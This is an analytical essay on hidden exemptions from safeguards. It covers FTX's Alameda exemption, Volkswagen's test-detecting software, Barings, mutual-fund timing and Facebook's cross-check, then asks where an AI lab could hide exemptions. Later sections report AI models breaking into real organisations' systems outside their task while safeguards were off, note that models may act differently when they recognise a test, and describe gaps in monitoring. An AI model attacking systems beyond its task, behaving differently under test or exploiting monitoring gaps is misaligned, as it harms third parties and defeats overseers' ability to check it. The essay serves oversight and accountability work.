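FTX had auditors and gave investors its audited accounts. Prager Metis audited the main exchange and issued reports in July 2021 and April 2022. A different firm, Armanino, audited the US business. Ray could not find any audited accounts for Alameda, so it seems no auditor checked both sides of the debt.

Auditors are supposed to take particular care with dealings between companies with the same owner. The SEC (2024) alleged that the most significant failure of FTX's auditor, Prager Metis, was not understanding the extra risk created by FTX's relationship with Alameda. Accounting Today's *Prager Metis to pay $1.95M for FTX audits, independence violations* quotes the complaint's allegation that the partner in charge "fundamentally did not understand FTX" or the markets it operated in. The SEC also alleged that the firm rushed to accept FTX as a client and assembled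 a team without the necessary knowledge.

Prager Metis agreed to pay $1.95 million, of which $745,000 was the penalty for the FTX audits. The rest concerned a separate case about its independence from other clients. In April 2026 the SEC also barred the audit partner, Francis Decker, from practising before it as an accountant, though he can apply for reinstatement after two years. According to King & Spalding's *SEC Settles with Audit Partner for Failures Related to FTX Audit* (2026), the SEC found that the audit team had too little evidence to support its opinion that FTX's accounts were fair. Both Prager Metis and Decker settled without admitting or denying the findings.

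By April 2022, an auditor who traced customer deposits to the bank accounts where they landed would have had a good chance of finding Alameda. Customers had been wiring dollars to Alameda since 2019, and its exemption from liquidation was almost two years old. Even an excellent auditor could not have seen everything by then, because Alameda took billions more from customers that May and June, and Singh moved the $8 billion debt to the obscure account at about the same time.

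Reconstructing the debt might still have been difficult. When Singh's engineers tried to separate the two companies' money in 2022, they gave up after several months, partly because FTX had not documented where the funds in various accounts came from.

### The warning at LedgerX

Some employees at LedgerX may have found Alameda's special treatment six months before FTX collapsed. LedgerX was a regulated US derivatives exchange that FTX's American business had bought in 2021. The evidence comes from a single *Wall Street Journal* report of October 5, 2023, which relied partly on unnamed sources. Other outlets repeated the report but did not independently confirm it.

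CoinDesk's *FTX Employees Knew About the Backdoor to Alameda Months Before Collapse* (2023) summarises the report as saying that the LedgerX team was checking whether FTX could use its main exchange's code in the United States. McCarthy's *Fired FTX worker who flagged Alameda back door* adds that on May 5, 2022, LedgerX's chief economist, Jim Outen, told his boss, chief risk officer Julie Schoening, that Alameda received special treatment in a few places in the code. Schoening replied that the offshore exchange had "less rigid rules" but that "we should clean up this sort of stuff".

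Schoening took the matter to LedgerX's chief executive, Zach Dexter, who discussed it with Singh. Singh reportedly removed a section of code, and Dexter believed this had solved the problem, but Alameda kept its privileges. If the report is right, the redundant code may explain why the privileges survived the removal, although nobody seems to have established which section Singh removed. Dexter would have needed someone independent of Singh to check whether the exemption was gone.

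LedgerX fired Schoening in August 2022. CoinDesk reported suggestions that she had irritated her bosses by raising the problems, but these don't establish why LedgerX fired her.

LedgerX's later owner, Miami International Holdings, disputes the story. It told McCarthy's outlet, DL News, that an internal investigation had found no evidence that any LedgerX employee knew of code "enabling Alameda to take FTX customer assets". But Outen's message, as McCarthy reports it, was about special treatment, and someone could notice that in the code without realising that it let Alameda take customers' money. The public evidence shows at most that LedgerX staff probably saw signs of the exemption, not that they understood the fraud.

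### How it came out

By September 2022, Bankman-Fried was considering closing Alameda. Wang testified about this at the trial (Schwartz, 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried wanted to shut down trading firm Alameda weeks before FTX*). The CFTC quotes a document in which Bankman-Fried suggested it might be time to shut Alameda down, but also wrote that "we can't really shut it down".

On November 2, CoinDesk published details of a leaked Alameda balance sheet. Much of Alameda's $14.6 billion in assets was FTT. The leak made people doubt that Alameda could pay its debts, though it did not reveal the exemption. Four days later the chief executive of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that Binance would sell its FTT, then worth more than $500 million. FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money.

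Bankman-Fried tweeted on November 7 that FTX was "fine" and could cover all its customers' holdings. FTX stopped withdrawals the next day. While seeking a rescue, he sent potential investors a balance sheet that listed minus $8 billion for a "hidden, poorly internally labeled" account. On November 9, Ellison told Alameda's staff that FTX had always allowed Alameda to borrow customers' money. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

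Ray signed his declaration on November 17, six days after taking charge. His list of unacceptable management practices included the "secret exemption of Alameda" from parts of the liquidation system, along with software that concealed the misuse of customers' funds. The CFTC later described the exemption as complete, so Ray had, if anything, understated it.

Alameda's exemption had lasted about two and a half years, and the new management found it within a week of gaining control of FTX's records and staff. That access made the exemption much easier to find, but FTX gave it up only because it ran out of money. An AI lab that excused a favoured customer from its safeguards would not necessarily face anything like a bank run, so the exemption could continue for as long as the people who knew about it kept quiet.

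### Which checks could have found it

An exemption can exist for a long time before anyone uses it. If Alameda had always kept enough collateral, its balances would have looked normal, even though FTX would not have liquidated the account in a crisis. An audit of balances can find missing money, but finding the permission itself requires checking the code and account settings.

A complete list of settings would have been especially useful at FTX. Sorting every account by whether it could go negative would have revealed Alameda, the other accounts Bankman-Fried controlled, and the "Korean" account, regardless of their names. But Wang and Singh oversaw the database, and they could have left those accounts out of a list that FTX supplied to an auditor.

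| Check | Could it have revealed the exemption? | Why, and what it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer testing | No | Customers could test only their own accounts, which FTX did liquidate. |
| Balance audit | Partly | Tracing deposits could have exposed Alameda's debt, but not a privilege it had not yet used. |
| Code review | Yes | The special treatment was in the code. A reviewer would have needed the version FTX was actually running, and the database to see the credit limit. |
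| Listing of every account's settings | Yes, if FTX could not edit the list | It would have shown the permission to go negative, the $65 billion limit and the disguised account. It could have missed exemptions written directly into the code. |
| Staff reports | Yes, if they reached someone independent | The reported LedgerX warning went to Singh, who had written some of the code. |

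## Hidden exemptions in emissions testing, banking, fund management and social media

Alameda's exemption became known because FTX ran out of money. Volkswagen, Facebook and several US fund managers were still solvent when outsiders discovered what they were hiding. At Barings Bank, an exchange in Singapore asked about a secret account seven weeks before the bank collapsed.

The fund managers are the closest match to FTX, because they secretly released favoured customers from a rule they had published themselves. Facebook did much the same, although people already knew its programme existed. Volkswagen evaded a government's rule, and a single trader at Barings evaded his employer's, so neither is strictly a hidden exemption. Both cases are still useful for judging which outside checks work when a company's own records are false.

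### How a Volkswagen recognised an emissions test

US regulators test a car's emissions on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds, which in the main city test takes about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 km. The pattern is public so that anyone can repeat the test, and manufacturers therefore know exactly what a car under test will do.

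Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and using false statements to import cars, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*. In a statement of facts attached to the plea agreement, the company admitted that supervisors realised in 2006 that it could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new US limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. It also admitted that engineers working for those supervisors designed software to turn the emission controls up during a test and down on the road, borrowing the idea from Audi, another company in the group.

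Keeping emissions low had drawbacks. Recirculating exhaust gas through the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the filter that catches it. On its larger engines, Audi injected a urea solution into the exhaust to reduce nitrogen oxides. Using less of the solution on the road allowed a smaller tank, more luggage space and longer intervals between services.

Contag, Li and colleagues worked out the details in *How They Did It* by taking apart the software of the engine control unit, the small computer that runs the engine. Bosch made the unit and, as far as they could tell, wrote all its code. Volkswagen then set the numbers that determined how the code behaved in each model.

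When the engine started, the software chose the clean mode if temperatures and air pressure were within certain ranges. These were so wide (the coolant could be anywhere from −50 to 140 °C) that almost every trip would start in that mode. The software then tracked how long the car had been moving and how far it had gone, and compared both with upper and lower limits set around known test cycles. If the car went outside the limits for one cycle, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the trip. When it had ruled out every test, it switched to the dirtier mode. A version from 2009 had seven pairs of limits, and later ones had ten.

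Contag and colleagues point out that such a detector doesn't have to be accurate, as long as its mistakes all go in one direction. If the software mistook an ordinary drive for a test, the car just ran cleanly unnecessarily, but the opposite mistake would have let a regulator measure the real emissions.

In 2012 parts of the exhaust system began to fail in customers' cars, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode on the road. They explained this to two supervisors, who each told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. The engineers then changed the software so that a car started in road mode instead of test mode and switched when it recognised a test. To make recognition more reliable, they had the software also check the steering wheel, which drivers don't turn during a dynamometer test. In a version that Contag and colleagues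 reconstructed, turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second was enough for the software to rule out some of the tests.

Some employees objected from the beginning. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the Audi function was pure "cycle-beating" and could not be used in that form in the American cars. That autumn, other engineers took their objections to a more senior supervisor, who decided to continue and told them, in effect, not to get caught.

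### The duty to disclose emission control devices

Engineers often have good reasons to reduce emission controls temporarily, such as protecting an engine from damage. US law therefore allows some exceptions but requires manufacturers to disclose them.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution*, an auxiliary emission control device is any element of design that senses something such as temperature, vehicle speed or engine speed in order to activate, modulate, delay or deactivate part of the emission control system. "Element of design" expressly includes software. The device becomes an illegal "defeat device" if it makes the controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet, unless one of these exceptions applies:

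- The official tests substantially include those conditions.
- The device is needed to protect the vehicle against damage or accident.
- It does no more than starting the engine requires.
- It is only for emergency vehicles and stops them losing power or speed because of the emission controls.

A manufacturer can't decide for itself that its device qualifies for an exception. During the Volkswagen fraud, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required an application for approval to list every auxiliary device and justify each one. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2016), a nonprofit research organisation, compared the US rules with European law. It found that the permitted exceptions were practically identical, but the two systems differed in how a manufacturer obtained an exception and in the penalties for hiding a device.

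An older General Motors case shows why an engineering reason is not enough to justify an exemption. According to Contag and colleagues, some Cadillacs built between 1991 and 1995 used a richer fuel-air mixture when the air conditioning was on, to stop the engine from stalling. Regulators tested cars with the air conditioning off, so they missed the extra carbon monoxide. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

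Volkswagen's staff described the emission controls to regulators in detail but left out the software that detected the test, without which the engine could not pass. The duty to disclose therefore did not reveal the software, but it did make the omission an offence. The law required a complete list, so regulators had to prove only that Volkswagen's was incomplete, not what the company had meant by a vague promise. None of the AI laws described earlier clearly requires a lab to give a regulator a comparable list of everything that can weaken a safeguard.

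### Three cars on the road

The ICCT hired a team at West Virginia University to measure how diesel cars performed in ordinary American driving. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who worked on the study.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three cars, labelled A, B and C. They rented A and C from separate agencies and got B from a private owner, so no manufacturer could prepare the cars. They scanned each car for fault codes and found none. They then fitted portable equipment to measure the exhaust on the move and drove five routes: a Los Angeles highway, the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road. They drove most routes twice, but only B covered all five.

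The team also had A and B tested on a dynamometer at the laboratory where the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, certifies vehicles. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Test | Car A (g/km) | Car B (g/km) | Car C (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official city test in the laboratory | 0.022 | 0.016 | – |
| Highway, Los Angeles | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
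| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Mountain road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| City, San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | – |
| City, San Francisco | – | 0.815 | 0.053 |

In the laboratory, vehicles A and B both emitted about half the limit or less. On the road, A emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and B emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. In Los Angeles city traffic, B emitted about 50 times as much per kilometre as it had in the laboratory. West Virginia University later identified both vehicles as Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015).

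Road tests are less controlled than laboratory tests, but the obvious differences don't explain a gap this large. With the equipment on board, cars A and B were about 10% heavier than the weight used in the official test. But the team started the road tests with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions, since they are usually highest just after a cold start. The portable equipment was also compared with the laboratory's instruments. Car C stayed near the limit on every route except the mountain road, so ordinary city driving did not make compliance impossible.

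Car B also made a round trip of nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but met the limit on some flat stretches of highway in cruise control. A shorter test on only those stretches might therefore have missed the excess emissions.

Thompson and colleagues found a large discrepancy that needed explaining, but they did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested that B might perform worse than C because its catalyst was too small, or because it injected urea sparingly so that the owner could refill the tank less often. They took the low laboratory results as further confirmation that A and B were working as intended, and they warned against generalising from three cars.

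### From the discrepancy to an admission

Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014, according to Automotive Fleet. For more than a year it told regulators that technical problems and unusual driving conditions were to blame. It recalled cars in December 2014, supposedly to fix the problem, but California retested them and found little improvement.

The regulators had strong leverage because Volkswagen could not sell a new model year without their approval. They made clear they would not certify the 2016 diesels until the company properly explained the emissions, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted installing the software. On September 18 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation, which covered four-cylinder diesels from the 2009 to 2015 model years, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air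 Act Violations*. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the cars' emissions on the road at up to 40 times the standard.

The admission came about a year and a half after the measurement, even though the measurement was right and the regulators took it seriously. If the regulators had not had the power to withhold approval, they would probably have had to find the code themselves.

### Searching the software afterwards

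Contag and colleagues later showed that this code could be found. They wrote a program that looked for the characteristic step in which the software compares time and distance with a pair of limits, and then checked whether those limits matched a known test. The program successfully analysed 924 software images for Volkswagen group cars and flagged a potential defeat device in 406 of them. In 333 of those, at least one of the test profiles was active. Analysing an image took less than two minutes on average, far less than a dynamometer test.

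Four firmware images that appear to date from December 2014 also contained the steering wheel check. California was already investigating by then, so Volkswagen seems to have kept releasing an improved detector while telling regulators that the emissions had innocent causes.

The researchers got much of Bosch's documentation from websites where enthusiasts trade it so they can modify their engines. They could not be completely certain that it was authentic, but they checked important parts against the code. The documents called the test detector the "customer-specific acoustic condition". A regulator skimming a list of functions would have had little reason to stop at that name.

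The program is much better at finding a known trick than a new one. In the Fiat 500X, Contag and colleagues found a simpler trick by hand, a timer that the program was not designed to find and would have missed. After 26 minutes and 40 seconds, the car switched to rules that let it clean its nitrogen oxide trap less often. Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test, but a timer doesn't require one, because official tests are usually over before the switch.

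AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, as a later section on testing explains.

### Account 88888 at Barings

Nick Leeson traded futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date) for Barings in Singapore. He was losing money and hiding the losses in an account numbered 88888, while his managers in London thought he was making almost riskless profits from small price differences between exchanges.

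Account 88888 was officially an errors account, where mistaken trades are normally held until someone sorts them out. In July 1992 Leeson had a computer consultant change the software so that the daily reports to London left out the account's trades. According to The Independent, staff and directors in Singapore believed that the account belonged to London, but nobody had reported it to London. Each office could therefore assume that the other was monitoring it.

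Barings' system produced two paper copies of each customer statement, one for the customer and one for the office. Leeson also told staff to shred the office copy for account 88888 and give him the other.

The losses were harder to hide from the Singapore exchange, SIMEX, because it required a deposit, called margin, against possible losses on open positions. Leeson reduced the deposit by setting one client's position against the opposite position in account 88888. Suppose a client has 1,000 contracts that gain if the market rises, and the secret account has 900 that gain if it falls. The exchange would require margin on all 1,900 contracts if it treated the positions separately, but on a net position of only 100 if a trader presented them as belonging together.

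Even with this trick he needed a lot of cash from London, which left a trail his managers could have followed without knowing about the account. According to Hansard (1995), the record of debates in the UK Parliament, they seem to have believed they were lending the money to clients. They did not ask why they were apparently lending more than £300 million against only about £31 million of collateral, and the bank's credit committee never formally reviewed the loans.

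SIMEX had records of which accounts Barings held at the exchange and how much margin was due on each. Anyone in London who compared those records with the bank's own list would have found the account, which appeared only in SIMEX's. Auditors treat omissions like this as a question of completeness. An auditor who carefully checked every account London knew about could not have found the missing one, because the records were individually plausible and the list was incomplete.

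On January 5, 1995, SIMEX asked Barings' Singapore office about a $100 million discrepancy in the margin for account 88888, The Independent reported. Leeson was away, and nobody else in the office seemed to know anything about the account. On January 11, the exchange wrote to demand an explanation from Simon Jones, Barings' chief operating officer in Asia. According to The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers*, the exchange also raised the possibility in the letter that Barings was itself financing the account, which would have broken the exchange's rules.

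So an outsider had identified the account by number and had a good idea of what was wrong with it, but the bank still collapsed on February 26 with losses of nearly £900 million. SIMEX had put its question to managers in the region where the problem was. The external auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, also found a serious discrepancy that January, but Leeson gave it false information. According to The Independent, Singapore's inspectors later alleged that two senior managers had tried to cover up the discrepancy and then played it down. The British inquiry did not share the inspectors' belief in a conspiracy at the top of the bank.

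By then Leeson had escaped detection for more than two years. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) reports that Barings' management, its internal and external auditors, and various supervisors and regulators missed the trading.

### Canary Capital and the mutual funds

A mutual fund pools many people's money and invests it. In the United States, a fund usually calculates the price of its shares once a day, at 4 p.m. New York time. That price can be stale if the fund owns Japanese shares, for example, because the Tokyo market closed many hours earlier. American news since then may make the Japanese shares very likely to rise the next day.

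Suppose a fund has $100 million of assets and 10 million shares, so each share costs $10. A trader expects the assets to be worth $102 million tomorrow and puts in $10 million today, which buys 1 million new shares. The next day the fund has $112 million and 11 million shares, worth about $10.18 each. The trader sells and makes roughly $182,000. The original investors have $101.82 million instead of the $102 million they would have had, so the trader's entire profit came from them.

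Investors call this market timing. It was not illegal in itself, but funds said in their prospectuses, the legal documents that describe a fund to investors, that they discouraged or prohibited it. Some also charged a fee for selling shares too soon, partly to compensate the other investors.

Canary Capital Partners, a hedge fund run by Edward Stern, made agreements with dozens of fund families between 2000 and 2003 that let it time their funds anyway. Quimbee's *State of New York v. Canary Capital Partners, LLC*, a summary of the case brought by New York's attorney general, says that managers sometimes waived the early-selling fee for Canary too. The managers never told the other investors. They had a reason to agree, because they earned fees on the additional money that Canary often left in their funds.

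This fits the definition of a hidden exemption almost perfectly. The managers had published the rule and controlled its enforcement, but they exempted a favoured customer and left the prospectuses unchanged. The exemption was also lucrative for Canary, which returned 49.5% after fees in 2000 and 28.5% in 2001, and had $730 million under management by 2002, according to ThinkAdvisor (2003).

The attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, also accused Canary of late trading, buying after 4 p.m. at the 4 p.m. price. This was illegal for everybody, so it was an ordinary breach of the law and not an exemption from a fund's own policy. But the SEC explained the harm in similar terms, saying late trading let "a favored investor" profit from news that the share price did not yet reflect. The SEC and Spitzer charged a Bank of America broker who had handled Canary's trades. A jury later acquitted him of most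 of the criminal charges and could not agree on the rest.

Spitzer's office learned about the scheme from Noreen Harrington, an insider who had worked for Stern's investment business and contacted the office in mid-2003. Investigators then used their legal powers to obtain the records. On September 3, Spitzer announced that trading schemes might be costing fund investors billions of dollars a year, according to Investment Executive's *New York investigation reveals mutual fund fraud*. Stern reached a preliminary settlement and agreed not to trade in mutual funds or manage public funds for ten years, according to CBS News.

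Canary was not the only favoured customer. ThinkAdvisor's *Spitzer, SEC Set Sights on FleetBoston's Columbia* (2004) reports that, in complaints from 2004, the SEC and Spitzer alleged that executives at the distributor of the Columbia funds had made timing arrangements with at least nine investors.

An ordinary investor had almost no chance of discovering this. In the example above, the original investors lose less than 0.2% of their money on a day when the fund goes up. An investor who tested the rule by trading rapidly would probably have received a warning and concluded that the fund enforced it. But the funds recorded every purchase and sale. A regulator who obtained those records and sorted them by customer could probably have found Canary without Harrington, but would have needed a reason to look.

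### Facebook's cross-check lists

Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) published rules on what its users could post and removed posts that broke them, often automatically. Automatic systems make mistakes, which can do more damage when they silence a head of government or a news organisation. Facebook therefore had a programme called cross-check, which gave certain people's posts an extra review before removal. *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (Meta, 2021) says that the company built the system to prevent "over-enforcement".

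In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Facebook's cross-check system, which provides for a second review, had "exempted high-profile users from some or all" of the platform's rules. A second review is a reasonable precaution and exempts nobody, provided that somebody actually does it. Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta’s Cross-Check Program* notes that people already knew the programme existed, but not how large it was. It covered millions of accounts and had allowed billions of views of posts that Facebook would otherwise have removed, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*.

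The report relied on documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had taken from the company. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes one of them, a confidential review from 2019. The reviewers concluded that favouritism was widespread and "not publicly defensible". They wrote: "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." Facebook's staff had therefore described a hidden exemption two years before the public heard about it. The review was marked as privileged legal advice, which made outsiders less likely to see it.

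Facebook's Oversight Board, which Facebook funds but does not run, might have discovered this earlier. The Board reviews the company's decisions about what to remove. In early 2021, while considering Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump, it asked whether his account had received ordinary treatment. Facebook mentioned cross-check in its answer but said that it applied to only a "small number of decisions". After the *Journal*'s report, Facebook admitted that it should not have used that phrase, and the Board complained that the company had not been "fully forthcoming".

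The Board had asked a good question, but it could not tell that the answer was misleading because it had no access to the lists or the enforcement data. Reviewers who depend on written answers can be misled even when the company does not intend to deceive them, because the person who writes the answer may not know all the facts either.

Facebook then asked the Oversight Board to review cross-check, and the Board's opinion, published in December 2022, disclosed much of what Facebook had left out. The company had told the Board that decisions on posts by people on the lists took more than five days on average. Many posts get most of their attention in the first day or two, so a delay that long can have nearly the same effect as an exemption. The Board also found that Meta did not track whether cross-check led to more accurate decisions, though that was supposedly the programme's purpose. In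 the Board's view, the design served business interests more directly than the company's human rights commitments.

Meta can fairly argue that the programme was never secret and that some of its protection was justified. The 2019 review is the strongest evidence against this defence, because Meta's own staff thought the company's public statements did not match its practice.

### Measurements, outside records and insiders

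West Virginia's road tests succeeded because Volkswagen's software reduced the emission controls in almost all ordinary driving. Any rental car would have revealed the problem, so the team needed very few cars and no cooperation from the company. The same approach would have failed with Canary, because the fund managers relaxed their rule only for chosen customers. An outsider could have tested the funds repeatedly and found the rule enforced each time, as most FTX customers would have found with automatic liquidation. Independent measurement is therefore a good way to catch a company that behaves well only when regulators are watching, but it is poor at detecting exemptions granted to a chosen few.

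Reconciliation can find a single favoured account, as it nearly did at Barings. It requires a record that someone outside the company created for their own reasons, and a person who can see both that record and the company's own. SIMEX had the margin figures but did not know what London had been told. London could have asked SIMEX for its list but relied on Leeson's reports. The outside record also has to be reasonably independent of the company. Leeson supplied some of the information that SIMEX used, which is how he understated the margin. If he had done so more thoroughly, SIMEX might have noticed nothing in January.

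Insiders can reveal almost anything, including why a company made an exception and who approved it. Harrington and Haugen exposed arrangements that affected relatively few customers or users and left hardly any public trace. But most people who knew about these schemes did not report them to anyone outside the companies. Volkswagen's engineers objected to supervisors in 2006 and again over the steering wheel check, and both times the supervisors approved the software. Facebook's reviewers also had no publicly visible effect for at least two years. An investigator can wait a long time for an insider to come forward, and cannot reliably tell whether silence means there is nothing to report.

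Who hears about the discrepancy also matters. California's regulators knew what the West Virginia team had found, partly because their own laboratory had tested two of the cars, and they could pursue it whether or not Volkswagen cooperated. Harrington went to an attorney general who could demand the funds' records. SIMEX instead wrote to a manager at Barings, and the bank collapsed seven weeks later.

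## Where an exemption could sit inside an AI lab, and the cases on record

Alameda's exemption was a database setting, and Leeson's secret was an account missing from a list. At an AI lab, someone could hide an exemption in at least seven places: the wording of the framework, the approval board, unreleased model versions, the settings on individual accounts, the coverage of monitoring, the scope of testing and the allocation of compute. Each would leave a different trace, and outsiders can see very few of those traces.

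### The wording and the approval board

A lab can favour a model by interpreting an unclear rule generously, without changing any software. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit and self-described AI industry watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the rule, but also called its own wording "ambiguous". OpenAI had tried to clarify the rule in the safety report it released with the model. On OpenAI's reading, the extra safeguards apply only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

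OpenAI published this reading, so it wasn't a hidden exemption, though it came out alongside a model that benefited from it. If a lab kept such a reading to itself, the evidence would be a legal memo or a message in which someone settled what the sentence meant. The date would matter a lot, because an interpretation made before the test results came in is much easier to believe than one made the week after.

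Rewriting a commitment's text leaves a more public record. OpenAI allows seven people or bodies to propose changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, including the general counsel and "executive leadership". But when it publishes a change, it doesn't promise to name who asked for it.

An approval board should produce a document for each decision. OpenAI says it writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable. If it released a model without that document, or wrote the document after the release, somebody probably skipped the approval step.

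IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays an example from Ronan Farrow, who investigated OpenAI for *The New Yorker*. In late 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, allegedly told the board that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork and found that "the most controversial features had not, in fact" been approved. If the account is right, a single request for documents revealed the discrepancy, but Toner could expect an answer because she was a director, and an outsider can't.

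### Models, accounts and machines

Labs also have models the public doesn't know about. The model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. If someone exempted such a model from the rules, the traces would be in its training records, the storage that holds its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the log of every job that loaded it. OpenAI lists detailed logging and approval by several people among its protections for unreleased weights, so an unrecorded copy should be hard to make without accomplices.

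The nearest equivalent to Alameda's permission to go below zero is a setting on one account, and labs can already create such settings. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), outside cyber evaluators and some early access partners work with reduced safeguards, and partners with access to Claude Mythos 5 use it without cyber safeguards. The same mechanism would presumably work for an investor's company. The exemption would leave an entry in the database of account settings and, if the lab keeps one, a history of who changed that entry.

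Employees may not need a special account to avoid the usual safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic was still building controls to stop its staff from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations", so staff could probably have done this deliberately too.

Gaps in monitoring are harder to interpret because the only evidence is missing records. OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it acknowledged in its technical report on the Hugging Face breach that it had concentrated on internal coding and not on research workloads. Anthropic admitted that its own monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. It watched some high-risk tests live, but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

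Both companies overlooked a whole type of work, which looks more like bad planning than favouritism. A gap around one executive's team would be much more suspicious. To find such a gap, someone would have to compare a list of everything that ran with a list of everything the monitors covered.

A lab also chooses which version of a model to test and what to test it for. Alan Chan, a research fellow at GovAI, told reporters that labs' published evaluations "maybe have not been representative" of where they had actually used the models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan was generalising from the July incidents. If a lab excused a model from testing, the version it tested might differ from the version in use, and only the lab could see that. The public safety report might also be missing a heading, which anyone can look for.

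Computing power is hard to use without leaving a record, because the software that allocates chips has to track how many each project gets. A project that used a lot of compute but appeared in no test report would warrant questions. A lab can also break a promise about compute itself, as former staff say OpenAI did after pledging a fifth of its compute to safety research.

### Safeguards off in July 2026

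The best public evidence that labs run powerful models without their usual protections comes from the labs. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said that its deployment safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test. The models lacked the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work for ordinary customers. They also lacked the production system prompt (standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) and "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before the first one carries them out.

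One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with protections on. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI measured how often models attacked systems outside their task. With the production coding software and system prompt, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the plainer instructions OpenAI uses for research models. So a secret exemption from these protections could easily be important enough to meet the definition's fifth condition.

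OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations, because a test environment that should have been sealed had a live connection. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions. They still had their safety training, so they were not helpful-only models.

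Neither case is a hidden exemption. Both companies admit that the safeguards were off, and the decision seems to have been routine, since Anthropic later called it "standard for cybersecurity evaluations". OpenAI had already disclosed in its Preparedness Framework that it tests models with refusals lowered, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have promised to use its public classifiers in such tests. Nobody has shown that either company favoured a particular model or team.

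In a letter of August 4, State attorneys general (2026) wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection and privacy statutes, and asked the company to preserve all potentially relevant records. No court seems to have ruled on this. Those records may show who decided to leave the safeguards off and what they had told others.

The public learned about OpenAI's incident from Hugging Face, which noticed the intruder and announced the attack before it knew the models were OpenAI's. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, and the two affected organisations that the company managed to reach had noticed nothing. Outsiders might never have known about Anthropic's incidents if the company hadn't searched for them and disclosed what it found.

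### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had committed at least three violations of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, sorts models into risk tiers from 1 to 3. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI assigned no tiers in its safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

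OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It also said that the Preparedness Framework, which it did use to assess GPT-5.6 and Astra, "remains the foundation" of its approach. When OpenAI published the newer document, it likewise said that the document applied relevant parts of the framework to specific legal obligations.

The reply covers part of the gap. OpenAI defines Tier 3 for cyber offence in almost the same words as its Critical threshold, so anyone who knows that Astra is Critical can work out its cyber tier. The framework has no table of tiers for harmful manipulation, so there was no tier to assign. But it does have three tiers for loss of control, and the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk. After the Hugging Face breach, readers had good reason to want to know whether Astra was in Tier 2 for loss of control, which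 means a model can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning.

OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and to publish "details" of its assessments without specifying that these include the tiers. It may therefore have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. It also says that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept a risk, which would be difficult if it hadn't assigned any.

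The allegation is unproved and OpenAI disputes it. Even if the Midas Project is right, this looks like an ordinary breach. OpenAI left the tiers out for all of its major releases since May, so it favoured none of them, and anyone who reads the reports can see the omission. It would look more like a privileged exemption if an executive had sent a message excusing Astra from a loss-of-control assessment to protect its launch date.

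### GPT-4 in India

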